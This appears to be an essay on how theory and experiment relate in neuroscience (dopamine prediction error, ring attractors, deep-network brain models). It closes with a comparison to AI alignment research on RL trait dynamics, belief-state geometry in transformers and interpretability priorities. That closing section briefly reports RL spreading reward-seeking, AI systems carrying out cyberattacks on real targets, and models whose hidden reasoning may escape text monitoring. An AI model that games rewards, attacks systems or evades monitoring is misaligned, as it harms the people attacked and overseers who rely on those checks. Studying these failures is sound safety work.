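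None of these institutions sets a deadline for testing a theory. Janelia (2025) offers theory group leaders renewable five-year appointments, and the Gatsby Unit's reviews come at about the same interval. A theorist could pass either kind of review with good papers on untested theories. Objections are likely to come sooner at Janelia, where a neighbour may have contrary data within weeks, than in a standalone group, whose members may have to find a laboratory willing to look for such data.

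### The case for embedding

Embedded theorists learn which measurements are possible and which are reliable. Published papers leave out much of this. Theorists can also influence an experiment before it starts, as the IBL's did. Berk Gercek, a doctoral student in the IBL, attended a five-day meeting where theorists and experimentalists wrote analysis software together. In the Simons Foundation's *Herding Cats for Effective Neuroscience Collaboration Across Continents* (2019), Gercek says that the two groups worked together more easily than people expect. The experimentalists knew how the data were produced, and the theorists knew the latest models and analysis methods.

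A theorist who works among experimentalists risks being drawn into data analysis at the expense of theory. Experimentalists always have more data than they can analyse, and helping them quickly brings thanks and shared papers, while a new theory may bring neither for years. Freeman defines theory as a set of strategies, tools and concepts for making sense of data, and says he rarely starts a collaboration with an idea of what he hopes to find. The essay in The Transmitter that complained about token theorists takes the opposite view, arguing that researchers are held back mainly by not knowing which computations to look for in the brain, and that better analysis cannot tell them.

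Both can be right about different problems. Freeman's approach suits a new kind of recording that nobody knows how to interpret. It would have been a poor way to find the ring attractor, which theorists had to guess from very little data.

Institutions can reduce the danger by hiring other people to do the analysis. The IBL started with three research software engineers and later tripled that number. The Simons Foundation's *Why We Need Computation to Understand the Brain* (2026) describes a collaboration on vision in which Adam Kohn leads the experiments, Byron Yu the data analysis and Christian Machens the modelling. Machens can work on models without also being the team's statistician.

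### The case for separate groups

A lone theorist in an experimental department has nobody to check the mathematics. A group of theorists can run a doctoral programme, criticize half-finished ideas and follow a question that no nearby laboratory is studying. At one Redwood seminar, questions took up so much of the hour that the speaker reached only the third of 25 slides. Sommer thinks this freedom is often as important as scientific training, because people solve problems out of curiosity, which nobody can force.

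Such groups can also drift away from studying the brain. Two of the six research leaders the Gatsby Unit lists describe their work entirely in terms of machine learning and mathematics, partly because the unit is meant to study learning in machines as well as brains. Most former Redwood members go into industry, and about half of Columbia's graduate students in theory go into AI, so working close to experimentalists does not prevent theorists from leaving neuroscience. The Transmitter's essay describes another kind of drift, in which theorists build models that few experimentalists understand and even fewer use.

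### Did the separate groups move closer to experiments?

The Gatsby Unit moved in with experimentalists after 17 years as a separate group. But the foundation that funded the unit also helped fund the experimental centre, so the move may reflect the funder's plans as much as any failure of separation. Redwood moved from a private institute to a university with many experimentalists, though Bannai and Chuang do not say that the experimentalists were the reason, and the centre still puts theory first. Columbia's centre was close to experimentalists from the start and later moved into the same building as many of them. In all three cases theorists ended up closer to experimentalists, but three cases are few, and only Gatsby is a clear example of a separate theory group moving in with them.

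They are also all successes. Most of the accounts come from anniversary articles, funders and the institutions themselves, so a theory group that closed after five years would probably not appear in them. Nobody seems to have made a controlled comparison of the arrangements, and one would be hard to make because the same people were involved in several of them. Abbott co-directed Columbia's centre, was a senior fellow at Janelia and helped found the IBL. Dayan and Peter Latham of the Gatsby Unit were also among the IBL's founders, as was Svoboda, who had worked at Bell Laboratories and Janelia.

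The Gatsby Unit's move allows a partial test. One could count how many of its papers had experimentalists as co-authors, and how many of its models were tested, before and after 2015. The same counts for Redwood, which stayed at Berkeley throughout, could show how much of any change was happening across the field anyway.

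## The dispute over whether theory lost touch with experiments

People who say that theory has lost touch with experiments may mean that theorists ignore data, that their theories cannot be tested, or that experimentalists ignore theory. These problems have different remedies, and a theorist's work can have one without another. Atick and Redlich's theory of the retina, for example, agreed well with recordings but mostly explained what physiologists already knew.

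### Crick's attack on neural networks

The charge of ignoring data was strongest in the late 1980s. In 1986 David Rumelhart, James McClelland and colleagues popularized backpropagation, a method for training artificial networks with several layers. Abbott names its spread and the spin-glass solution of Hopfield's network as the two developments that prepared the field's rapid growth. According to The Scientist's *Neural Nets Are Sparking Heated Debates Among Their Enthusiasts*, courses and doctoral programmes had to turn students away. A study for DARPA, the US military's research agency, suggested spending more than $400 million on neural networks over eight years.

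Crick (1989), in *The recent excitement about neural networks*, granted that the new algorithms had remarkable properties but objected that most of the networks were unrealistic in important respects. Francis Crick, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, knew the modellers well and had co-written a chapter on the cortex for their 1986 book. One of his main targets was backpropagation. The method needs examples for which the trainer has the right answers. In the simplest version, the error e of an output neuron is the difference between the right firing rate and the actual one. A neuron j in an earlier layer has no right answer of its own, so the method gives it a share of the blame:

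eⱼ = F′(hⱼ) Σᵢ wᵢⱼ eᵢ

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight from neuron j to neuron i, and F′(hⱼ) is the slope of neuron j's response curve at its current input. Each weight then changes in proportion to the receiving neuron's error and the sending neuron's rate. A computer does this easily. In a brain, neuron j would need to receive the errors of all the neurons it contacts and the strength of its synapses onto them, but its axon carries spikes only away from the cell.

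A modeller can reply that backpropagation is just a way to find weights, and that the finished network may still resemble a brain. Crick cited a good example from 1988, when David Zipser and the experimentalist Richard Andersen trained a network to work out an object's position relative to the head from its position on the retina and the direction of the eyes. Neurons in the middle layer came to combine the two signals much as cells in the monkey's parietal cortex do. Zipser and Andersen clearly hadn't ignored the data, though their result doesn't explain how a brain could learn such weights.

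Crick said in a recorded interview that ideas from brain-like computing would probably become more and more useful, but that nobody could be sure in advance.

Anthony Zador told The Transmitter in 2025 that the complaint about theorists and data was common in the 1990s and is now rare. This is one person's impression, and his institution had a Swartz centre. But his impression fits other changes. Laboratories now publish recordings that anyone can analyse, and Fiete's group used other people's data to test the attractor models of both grid cells and head direction. The complaint could also have become rare because theorists and experimenters stopped reading each other's work.

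Disagreement about what theory is for has lasted longer. In 2019 dozens of theorists and experimentalists met in San Antonio, Texas, to discuss the future of theory. In *On the role of theory and modeling in neuroscience*, Levenstein, Alvarez and other participants reported continuing confusion about how the field should develop, use and evaluate theories. They recommended judging a theory by the problem it is meant to solve. Descriptive, mechanistic and interpretive models can all be good, but they need different evidence.

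### Prediction and postdiction

In 2008 Abbott conceded part of the complaint about predictions. He wrote that theorists had made some predictions that experimentalists later confirmed, but that postdictions, which account for results already known, were far more numerous and often more interesting. He thought this was natural in a science where experimentalists had "gotten a big head start", and noted that some of the most celebrated successes in physics were postdictions. Astronomers had known for more than half a century that Mercury's orbit turns about 43 seconds of arc per century faster than Newton's theory allows. In 1915 Einstein derived this figure from equations that had no constant he could adjust to fit it.

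The missing constant matters more than the date. In the same article, Abbott explains Bayesian inference, the rule for updating a belief in the light of an observation. In terms of odds, the rule is

new odds = old odds × P(observation if the theory is true) / P(observation if it is false)

Suppose an experiment could have turned out in ten equally likely ways, and a theory allows only the one that occurred. The odds in the theory's favour rise tenfold, so if it started with a 10% chance of being right, it now has about a 53% chance. If its author could have adjusted the theory to fit any of the ten results, the odds do not change. The calculation is the same whether the experiment came before or after the theory.

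In practice, it still matters whether a theory came before or after the result it explains, because readers cannot see how many versions a theorist tried before one fitted. A prediction published in advance removes the suspicion that the theory was adjusted to match the result. Abbott judges a postdiction by whether it generalizes to other systems and provides valuable new ways of thinking. This test is sensible but vague, since almost any theorist can claim to have provided a new way of thinking.

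In 2015, Rafael Yuste, an experimentalist at Columbia University, asked for stronger evidence. He was not convinced that anyone had clearly validated a biologically inspired network model. Many findings were consistent with one model or another, but he saw no rigorous demonstration using causal experiments, in which the experimenter changes a network's activity instead of only observing it. He did not object to network models in general, and had argued that year that groups of neurons, rather than single cells, might be the basic units of brain function.

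Yuste suggested that a successful model should accurately predict an animal's behaviour, its perceptual state or the future activity of the network, and that it might also help doctors design treatments. He mentioned a stricter standard from David Tank, one of his mentors, who argued that we should be able to build a circuit if we truly understand it.

At the time, the best evidence for a ring attractor was Seelig and Jayaraman's images of the fly's compass, which they called only suggestive. Two years later, Sung Soo Kim, Jayaraman and colleagues used light to set the compass to a new direction, and the network maintained it. This was the kind of causal experiment Yuste had found missing, so his doubt no longer applies to all network models.

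The success is smaller by his other standards. The models correctly implied how the compass would respond, but only qualitatively. Modellers have simulated the compass from its wiring, which comes close to Tank's standard, although they had to choose the synapse strengths. Nobody seems to have used a ring attractor to design a treatment. For grid cells, the main evidence still comes from observing activity as the surroundings change or the animal sleeps, so a milder version of Yuste's doubt remains reasonable there. The ring model does better on Abbott's test because theorists developed it for rats and it also describes flies and zebrafish.

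The ring model of the visual cortex is also evidence that network theories can be tested, because it seems to have failed.

Abbott is less worried than Yuste about models that nobody has eliminated. Theorists had proposed many circuits for the visual cortex without reaching a consensus, and he called this wealth of ideas a success, arguing that many of them were probably right in one way or another. That may be true of a brain area where several mechanisms work together, but his praise for so many competing ideas is hard to reconcile with his view, in the same article, that theorists filter out most ideas before anyone spends time on an experiment.

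### Random walk science

The essay on token theorists in The Transmitter directs the complaint at experimentalists. Its author once reviewed a paper that was technically strong but did not make clear which hypothesis the data supported or contradicted. After the journal rejected it, the paper's first author complained on social media that the reviewer did not understand how science works, and that scientists should measure things first and think of hypotheses afterwards. Many people agreed with the first author.

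The essay calls the result "random walk science". Researchers without a hypothesis choose their next experiment according to what they did last, so each experiment takes them a short way in an arbitrary direction. Progress would be slow, because after 100 steps in random directions a walker is typically about 10 steps from the start, compared with 100 for someone who keeps to one direction. The essay bases its diagnosis on the work of the physicist John Platt, who argued in 1964 that some fields advance faster because they test hypotheses more rigorously.

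Anthony Movshon recalls a colleague saying that in a mature field theorists tell experimentalists what to measure, while in an immature one experimentalists tell theorists what to model.

One reply is that a theory can steer research in the wrong direction. Ranck found head-direction cells before anyone had an attractor model of them. Theorists did predict cells that fire on a lattice before experimenters found grid cells, but they expected the lattice to be square. In a reply to Yuste, Mikail Rubinov wanted researchers to look for patterns in the large new data sets first and then build theories from them, as the theory of evolution followed a long effort to catalogue living things. Churchland and Abbott concluded nearly the opposite in *Conceptual and technical advances define a key moment for theoretical neuroscience* (2016), arguing that the new recordings make models more necessary because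 someone has to interpret the results.

Both sides can cite cases from the history of neuroscience, so it would help to know how common each kind is. The essay relies mostly on its author's experience, including the 2023 course whose students went back to much the same work. The author was surprised that a short-lived certificate in computational neuroscience at Harvard attracted mostly experimentalists, though they came partly because they wanted a credential for technical jobs.

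Counting citations or joint papers between theorists and experimentalists would measure the separation more directly, but nobody seems to have done this for neuroscience. The nearest figures come from ecology and evolution, where Tim Fawcett and Andrew Higginson reported in 2012 that each additional equation per page was associated with 28% fewer citations overall and 35% fewer from nontheoretical papers. This is only a correlation, and papers with many equations may also differ in subject. But it suggests that some theory goes unread because it is hard to read, and that theorists as well as experimentalists could change this.

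### How a theory of dopamine shaped the experiments

According to the essay, theory has strongly guided experiments on how the parietal cortex contributes to decisions about what an animal sees. It has also strongly guided experiments on dopamine, where the theory came from machine learning.

In the early 1990s Wolfram Schultz recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys that received juice. *The dopamine circuit as a reward-taxis navigation system* summarizes the classic findings. The neurons normally fire about four or five spikes per second. An unexpected reward makes them fire faster. If a cue reliably comes before the reward, they respond to the cue instead of the reward. If the expected reward then fails to arrive, they fire more slowly than normal.

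Read Montague, Peter Dayan and Terry Sejnowski recognized this pattern in temporal difference learning, a method that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto had developed for training machines. They published their theory in 1996, and a well-known article with Schultz followed in 1997. The method learns from the prediction error δ described earlier, changing the value V a little after every error:

new V = old V + α δ

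Suppose a cue comes just before a reward of 1, V is the value of the cue, and the learning rate α is 0.2. On the first trial V is 0, so the reward causes an error of 1 and V rises to 0.2. On the second trial the error is 0.8. After ten trials V is about 0.89, and the reward causes an error of 0.11. The cue still arrives without warning, so it now causes an error of 0.89. If the reward then fails to come, the error at the time it was due is −0.89. These errors match Schultz's observations.

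The theory thus explained existing data at first, but the theorists had little room to adjust it because they had taken the learning rule from computer science instead of designing it to fit the neurons. Experimenters could also use the theory to predict new results. If a monkey already expects juice after one picture, and a second picture then appears alongside the first, the juice causes no prediction error and the second picture should acquire no value. In 2001 Pascale Waelti, Anthony Dickinson and Schultz found that dopamine neurons barely responded to such a picture. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg, Patricia Janak and colleagues used light to activate rats' dopamine neurons when an expected reward arrived. The rats then learned about the redundant cue, as they should if dopamine acts as the error signal.

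In the review *Updating dopamine reward signals*, Schultz (2013) found that the activity of dopamine neurons matched the error in temporal difference models well. But other researchers were finding slow rises in dopamine as animals approached a reward. These were hard for the theory to explain, since the errors should disappear once an animal has learned the route. In *What does dopamine mean?*, Berke (2018) pointed to evidence that dopamine conveys how much a reward is worth working for and promotes movement. He also raised a problem for any theory that gives dopamine two jobs, because the receiving cells would need to know whether a rise means "learn" or "move".

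Kim, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *A unified framework for dopamine signals across timescales*, used both sudden jumps along a virtual track and changes in the scene's speed to separate value from error. On the example track with values of 10, 12, 15, 19, 24 and 30, a mouse moving at twice the speed skips every other position, so its errors on leaving the first and third positions are 5 and 9 instead of 2 and 4. The value of each position is the same at either speed. The team found that the signal at the same place grew with speed, which favours the error theory.

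Supporters of the value theory had also suggested that the slow rises in dopamine occur separately from the neurons' spikes. Kim and colleagues therefore measured activity in the cell bodies and axons, as well as dopamine release, and found the error signal in all three. *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal phasic and ramping reward prediction error* also reports fast and slowly rising error signals from mice in virtual reality.

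The error theory still does not explain everything. Schultz (2019), in *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity*, had already written that the various dopamine signals "seem to defy a simple unifying concept". In *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, mice ran down a virtual hallway for sugar water, and the slow rise in dopamine appeared only when the pauses between trials were short. The simple equation for δ does not include these pauses. Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024), who include two of the researchers behind the 2020 experiment, write in *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond* that the original theory is probably too simple. In 2026 *Continuous Temporal Difference Learning as a Unifying Theory of Dopamine Function* proposed a revised version in which the brain calculates changes in value quickly but stores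 values slowly. This version also explains why the slow rises fade as an animal learns.

The theory may therefore be partly wrong, but it has been very useful. Without it, nobody would have had a reason to move a mouse instantly along a track. It was useful partly because δ is a single number that experimenters can compare with the activity of one kind of neuron. Theorists of larger circuits seldom have such a simple quantity to test.

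### Deep networks that predict the cortex

Deep networks, which have many layers, have changed the dispute because their users cannot be accused of ignoring data. Researchers usually begin by training a network to recognize objects in photographs. They then show the same photographs to the network and to a monkey while recording from its visual cortex, and fit each neuron's firing rate with a weighted sum:

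predicted rate = c + Σₖ βₖ aₖ

Here aₖ is the activity of unit k in one layer of the network, and the constants c and βₖ are fitted to the neuron's responses to some of the photographs. The score is how accurately the formula predicts responses to the remaining photographs, corrected for the neuron's own variability. In 2014 Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues used this method to account for about half of the explainable variation in neurons' responses in a high-level visual area. They had trained the network only to recognize objects, not to imitate neurons.

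Models of this type have since become much larger. Meta says in *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) that its model predicts the human brain's response to almost any sight or sound and lets researchers test theories without human subjects. Neuroscience News' *Digital Mouse Brain Twin Offers New Window Into Neural Function* describes a model of the mouse's visual cortex on which scientists could run millions of experiments at once. Researchers can search such models quickly for interesting effects, but whatever they find remains a hypothesis about the real brain until someone tests it there.

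The common objection is that these models predict without explaining. Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, says in The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience* (2026) that "you can't explain one black box with another black box". Abbott anticipated this difficulty in 2008, when he thought that researchers who had all of an artificial network's equations and connections would still be unlikely to work out what task it was built for. Neuroscientists remain divided over whether such models will help them understand the brain, according to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026).

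Physics-style models have the opposite weakness. The ring model explains with two constants why a bump of activity forms and persists, but nobody would use it to predict a particular cell's spikes on a particular trial. In a blog post, mptouzel, who spent about ten years in computational neuroscience, describes engineers who optimize performance and physicists who optimize insight, and says the two groups rarely talk. The post's main example is feedback between neurons, which physicists had studied for 40 years. The engineers' leading networks still sent signals in only one direction, and engineers added feedback later, when those networks struggled with recordings from deeper brain areas. mptouzel also says the two groups' citations overlap remarkably little, but gives no figures.

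The two approaches can be combined. Samuel Gershman of Harvard, who co-wrote the dopamine study, and a colleague have argued that a theory can serve as the starting assumption of a statistical model. The data then determine the theory's constants and can also count against it. They illustrate this with the temporal difference theory of dopamine.

Another way is to look for experiments for which good models make different predictions. If two networks predict nearly the same firing rates for every ordinary photograph, researchers can tell them apart with an image for which one predicts 60 spikes per second and the other 10. In a case described in the Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026), leading models seemed to predict brain activity equally well until researchers used them to generate images meant to set neurons'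 firing to precise levels, and showed these to monkeys. At Columbia, Nikolaus Kriegeskorte also tries to make models' predictions diverge, as he explains in the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026). The dopamine study used the same logic to compare short equations instead of networks.

A network can also seem to predict something that its makers built into it. Several groups had trained networks to track position and found units that resembled grid cells. In 2022 Fiete, Mikail Khona and a colleague analysed more than 11,000 such networks and found that grid-like units appeared only under very specific constraints, some unlike anything in biology. In Slashdot's *Study Urges Caution When Comparing Neural Networks To the Brain*, Fiete warns researchers to be careful when judging whether deep networks make genuinely new predictions.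 This is postdiction again, but it is harder to spot because the choices that produce the result are details of training rather than constants in an equation.

In The Transmitter's *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, the computer scientist Mariya Toneva proposes experimenting on AI models. Researchers can seldom tell from a high score why a model resembles the brain, she argues, so they should alter mechanisms inside the model and see whether the resemblance remains. Her group did this to find out why language models trained only on text predict the auditory cortex's response to speech. The Transmitter's *Trading places* describes a wider exchange in which neuroscientists have become more interested in prediction while machine-learning researchers have turned to causal explanation.

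### Building models without a theorist

Until recently, an experimentalist who wanted to fit an advanced model usually needed a theorist to do it. Brian DePasquale, a theorist, used to spend months on such work for collaborators. He writes in The Transmitter's *Models at the speed of thought* that an experimentalist can now get a fitted model and an explanation from an AI agent in an afternoon. The system described in The Transmitter's *Should neuroscientists vibe code* reproduced textbook results such as the tuning of cells in the visual cortex.

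DePasquale expects theorists to gain as well. Abbott argued in 2008 that theorists can propose and reject models faster than any laboratory can test them. DePasquale says this was never quite true, because turning an idea into working code took so long that many ideas stayed in notebooks. AI agents remove most of that work. They can also search millions of possible models and help with mathematics that used to take years of training, such as the methods physicists brought from spin glasses.

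He warns that some of the models agents find will be artefacts of the search, like coronium, an element that astronomers inferred from a real line in the sun's spectrum but that turned out not to exist. He also warns that students may lose the understanding that comes from building a model piece by piece.

The seven neuroscientists who responded to the essay were mostly enthusiastic, but some had worries. One said that AI-written code regularly seems to test a modeller's idea but contains errors or hidden assumptions. The same respondent feared that researchers would produce even more models just to publish, when they should aim for something a person can understand and check. Another said that if neuroscientists had all the models they wanted, they would need stricter ways to choose among them.

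A simple calculation supports the call for stricter tests. If a wrong model has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, and a researcher tries 20 unrelated wrong models, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. Keeping some data aside for a final test helps, as long as the researcher uses that data only once.

It is less clear how the tools will affect relations between theorists and experimentalists. Many students in the 2023 course already took "computation" to mean fitting an established model to finished data. Faster fitting doesn't supply the question that their teacher found missing, although an experimentalist who can try out a theory in an afternoon may be more willing to take one seriously. Theorists can use agents to search published experiments, and one respondent was glad that they no longer have to rely on a close experimental collaborator. Abbott went to Marder's laboratory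 almost daily because he could not have learned the biology any other way. Theorists and experimentalists will have fewer practical reasons to meet if they can find data and fit models without each other's help.

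## Theory and experiment in AI alignment compared with neuroscience

AI alignment researchers try to ensure that AI systems behave as people intend. *The Alignment Project*, a call for proposals from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), sets out two main questions: how to design systems that do not attempt dangerous actions, and how to stop such actions if a system attempts them anyway.

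Experimenters in this field observe how models behave and examine the activity inside them. Anthropic's *Alignment*, the web page of the team that studies the company's Claude models, lists an October 2026 report on unintended actions by Claude during tests and internal use. Theorists try to work out what a training method will produce, or what a model that performs well must contain. The same people often do both, because anyone with a theory about neural networks can train a small one and look inside it without a laboratory.

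### Which traits training spreads

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which they score a model's answers and make high-scoring answers more likely. This can also make unintended traits more common, such as aiming for a high score instead of doing the task well. In December 2026 Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) explains that most arguments on the subject are qualitative, and that measurements would give researchers a common way to test them.

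A closely related approach borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Suppose 20% of a model's answers have some trait and earn an average reward of 0.6, while the rest earn 0.5. If training makes each answer more or less common in proportion to its reward, then

change in the trait's share = covariance of trait and reward / average reward = 0.016 / 0.52 ≈ 0.03

and the share rises to about 23%. The trait does not have to cause the higher reward. It can spread because it happens to occur in better answers, just as a gene can spread because it sits next to a useful one.

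*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a test on small language models. The experimenters rewarded answers for a hidden quality and gave some answers a trait that was correlated with it. Traits positively correlated with the quality spread and negatively correlated ones declined, as the Price equation implies. A trait that none of the answers had could not spread, however strong the correlation. The close fit supports the theory only modestly, because the equation is mostly an accounting identity and should hold if one measures the covariance correctly.

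Van der Weij and colleagues also make a riskier prediction. For a fixed amount of computing, more varied training should favour strategies that work on every kind of task, such as seeking reward. Suppose 1,000 rounds of training are divided equally among 10 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can earn reward in at most 100 rounds, whereas working out what the scorer rewards can help in all 1,000. With 100 kinds of task, each trick can help in only 10 rounds, but the general strategy can still help in all 1,000. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis from a toy model in which reward-seeking can win even if it is very rare at the start, provided the training is varied enough.

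### Newcomers from physics and neuroscience

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and an early interpretability researcher, asked neuroscientists for help in a keynote given by video at Cosyne 2026 in Lisbon. Olah asked for the talk to stay off YouTube. In *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), an attendee reconstructed it from notes.

According to the attendee, Olah said that the audience had "two to three years" to influence what AI does to the world. He argued that language models have neurons, as brains do, but are much easier to study because researchers can read and change every weight. If neuroscientists cannot understand a language model, they probably cannot understand a brain either.

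The attendee accepted both points but thought Olah had misjudged the audience, because people who wanted to study intelligence in general had mostly left for AI already and those who remained wanted to understand animals. The attendee was "probably still more interested in worm intelligence than the superhuman variety". The audience applauded an openly hostile question, and some people posted mocking images in the conference chat. This is one person's account, but it fits the drift of Columbia's theory students into AI.

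Adam Shai and Paul Riechers did move. They founded Simplex, a research organization that studies how AI models represent the world. Shai earned a doctorate at Caltech and was most recently a researcher at Stanford, according to MATS, a programme that trains people in alignment research. He told Mahalingam (2025), in the interview *Understanding intelligence*, that he had trained rats and recorded their neurons, and that ChatGPT shocked him because nothing in a decade of neuroscience had prepared him for how well such a simple design would work. Riechers was a theoretical physicist who studied the limits of prediction and, according to MATS, had spent five years as a research fellow in Singapore.

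Simplex is still looking for people with backgrounds like its founders'. The Astera Institute, the private research organization that supports it, says in *Research Scientist* that it prefers a doctorate in physics, neuroscience, mathematics, computer science or a comparable field.

### A prediction about belief states

Shai and Riechers's first result is a good example of a physics theory predicting a structure inside neural networks. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) started from computational mechanics, which physicists developed to study how well anyone can predict a chaotic system.

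One of their examples is a source that repeats a 0, then a 1, then a random digit. An observer who starts at an unknown point has to work out which of the three steps comes next. The observer's belief state is the list of probabilities for the three steps, and the word implies nothing about consciousness. After each digit x, the best update is

new belief in step j = Σᵢ (old belief in step i) × P(x and then j, given i) / P(x)

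where P(x) is the probability that the observer gave to x beforehand.

| Digits seen | Next is the fixed 0 | Next is the fixed 1 | Next is random | Chance that the next digit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The last two rows give the same chance for the next digit but different chances for the digits after it. If the next digit is 0, the one after it must be 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. A good predictor therefore has to distinguish the two cases, even if it is trained only to predict the next digit.

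Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be drawn as a point in a triangle. For a source called Mess3, the points for all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues predicted that a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, would contain the same fractal after training on Mess3.

At each position in a text, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. In this network the list had 64 numbers, a. The team used linear regression to look for a flat projection that matched the beliefs:

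belief ≈ W a + c

W and c are constants fitted by the regression. The projection closely resembled the predicted fractal. The fractal appeared gradually during training, and it still appeared when the team fitted the regression to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the regression put every point near the middle of the triangle, so the method could not have produced the fractal by itself.

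The fractal is nevertheless weaker evidence than it looks that the network represents belief states. In Mess3, one can calculate the belief state from the probabilities of the next token (the unit of text that a model predicts), and vice versa, so a network that represented only those probabilities would show the same fractal. The ring in waking mice had a similar weakness as evidence.

A second source with 36 belief states, several of which predict the same next token, gave a better test. Distances between beliefs explained 95% of the variation in distances within the network's representation, compared with 31% for distances between next-token predictions. Here the beliefs were spread over several layers and had largely disappeared from the last one, which only has to predict the next token.

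The team calculated the shapes from the sources alone, without looking at the networks, which left little room to adjust them. They published the prediction and the result together, as Laughlin had done with the fly's eye. The mathematics did not guarantee that the prediction would hold, because someone had built a transformer by hand that solved the second task perfectly without representing beliefs in this linear way. But the sources had only three to five hidden states, and the experiments did not show that the networks used the beliefs.

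The work could also have started from control or reinforcement learning. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), a follow-up on how transformers represent agents that interact, traces the same idea in those fields back to 1965.

### From small networks to language models

The first follow-up papers were about how transformers compute beliefs and how they handle more complicated sources. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes an algorithm by which attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions, can update beliefs within the limits of the transformer's design.

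In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained networks on a source consisting of five independent parts, each with three dimensions. A complete description of the joint belief needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking each part separately takes only 5 × 2 = 10. The networks saw a single stream of tokens with no sign of the five parts, yet they used about 10 dimensions. Larger networks gave similar results, so limited capacity does not explain the finding. When the parts were not quite independent, the networks first learned the lower-dimensional description, although it made their predictions worse, and only gradually added dimensions.

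Researchers next looked for belief states in ordinary language models, which had not been trained on such sources. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models sequences of 20,000 tokens from 40 artificial sources. The models had to learn each source from the sequence. After about 15,000 tokens, linear regression on the best layer's activations explained between 83 and 99% of the variation in the belief states.

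Balcells and colleagues also changed the beliefs. They took the difference between the current belief and another one and added it to the residual stream, and the model's predictions shifted towards those that fitted the new belief. Changes in the last third of the layers worked best. Later layers tended to restore the original prediction after changes in early layers. Installing an unrelated belief did not produce the target prediction, so the effect did not come just from disturbing the model.

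This resembles the light experiment on the fly's compass, but it supports a weaker conclusion. The compass held its new direction and kept updating it, whereas Balcells and colleagues installed a belief at each of the last few positions and measured only the next prediction. A belief state includes the next-token probabilities, and changing these alone might have shifted the prediction. The team could also change the rest of the belief, but could not tell whether doing so affected later predictions.

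The choice of sources also limits the result, because the team picked ones that the models could predict well. The smallest of the six models often did poorly even on these. Control sequences that lacked the longer patterns also gave surprisingly high scores for most types of source, so part of each score reflects something other than belief tracking. The most informative finding is that the advantage over these controls was larger for the sources where the theory predicted it would be.

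The researchers went from the first small networks to an intervention in open language models in a little over two years. They still cannot calculate the right belief states for English, because it has far too many possible hidden states.

### Interpretability turns to nearer uses

While Simplex was extending its theory, two large companies moved their interpretability teams towards more immediate problems. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to problems it could help solve directly, using experiments to measure progress.

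Anthropic followed a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main aim had been to understand networks completely by taking them apart into components. It now prioritises work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic's newest models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading their text may no longer be enough to catch bad behaviour. The company also needs to find out why Claude and other systems have sometimes misbehaved, including by carrying out cyberattacks on real targets.

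Complete explanations had proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text was going well. Anthropic already uses such tools for monitoring, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The change shows how little time a company may allow for a theory with no immediate use, but it is not a rejection of theory, since the team continues some basic research on how models think and generalize.

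### Paying people while they learn

The history of neuroscience suggests four possible lessons for alignment. The arguments about how easy networks are to study come from Olah and Shai, but the comparisons with fellowships, grants and institutes that follow are inferences.

Alignment already has something like the Sloan-Swartz fellowships, which paid physicists while they learned biology. MATS and Open Philanthropy supported the researcher who discovered the belief-updating algorithm in the 2025 paper, and Shai supervised the work. One lead author on the 2026 study of language models also did that work as part of MATS, and Riechers and Shai now take on newcomers through the programme.

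The Alignment Project invites people just beginning to explore the subject and, according to AISI, gives grants of up to £1 million. But under AISI's 2025 *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, it normally pays monthly in arrears, after reports on agreed milestones. These terms give a beginner less freedom to learn than a Sloan fellow had.

Newcomers to alignment may need less of this freedom. A physicist who turns to neural networks has less to memorize than Abbott did and can start with a small experiment, as Riechers and Shai did. If Olah is right about the two to three years, a three-year fellowship would end too late to help. So short programmes look more suitable, at least for people who can already program.

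### Requiring mixed teams

It is unclear whether any alignment funder has a rule like that of CRCNS, the American programme that required theorists and experimentalists to apply together. AISI's Alignment Project comes close in its wording. AISI calls progress "an interdisciplinary effort", and Research Connect's listing *AISI Alignment Project* describes the money as being for interdisciplinary teams. But AISI's 2025 guidance defines eligible applicants by whether they work at a university, non-profit or company, a definition that would let a group of theorists apply alone.

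According to its guidance, AISI also gave shortlisted applicants four weeks with a "Research Sponsor" to complete their proposals. A sponsor can point out that a theory has no test, but will not run one as a partner would.

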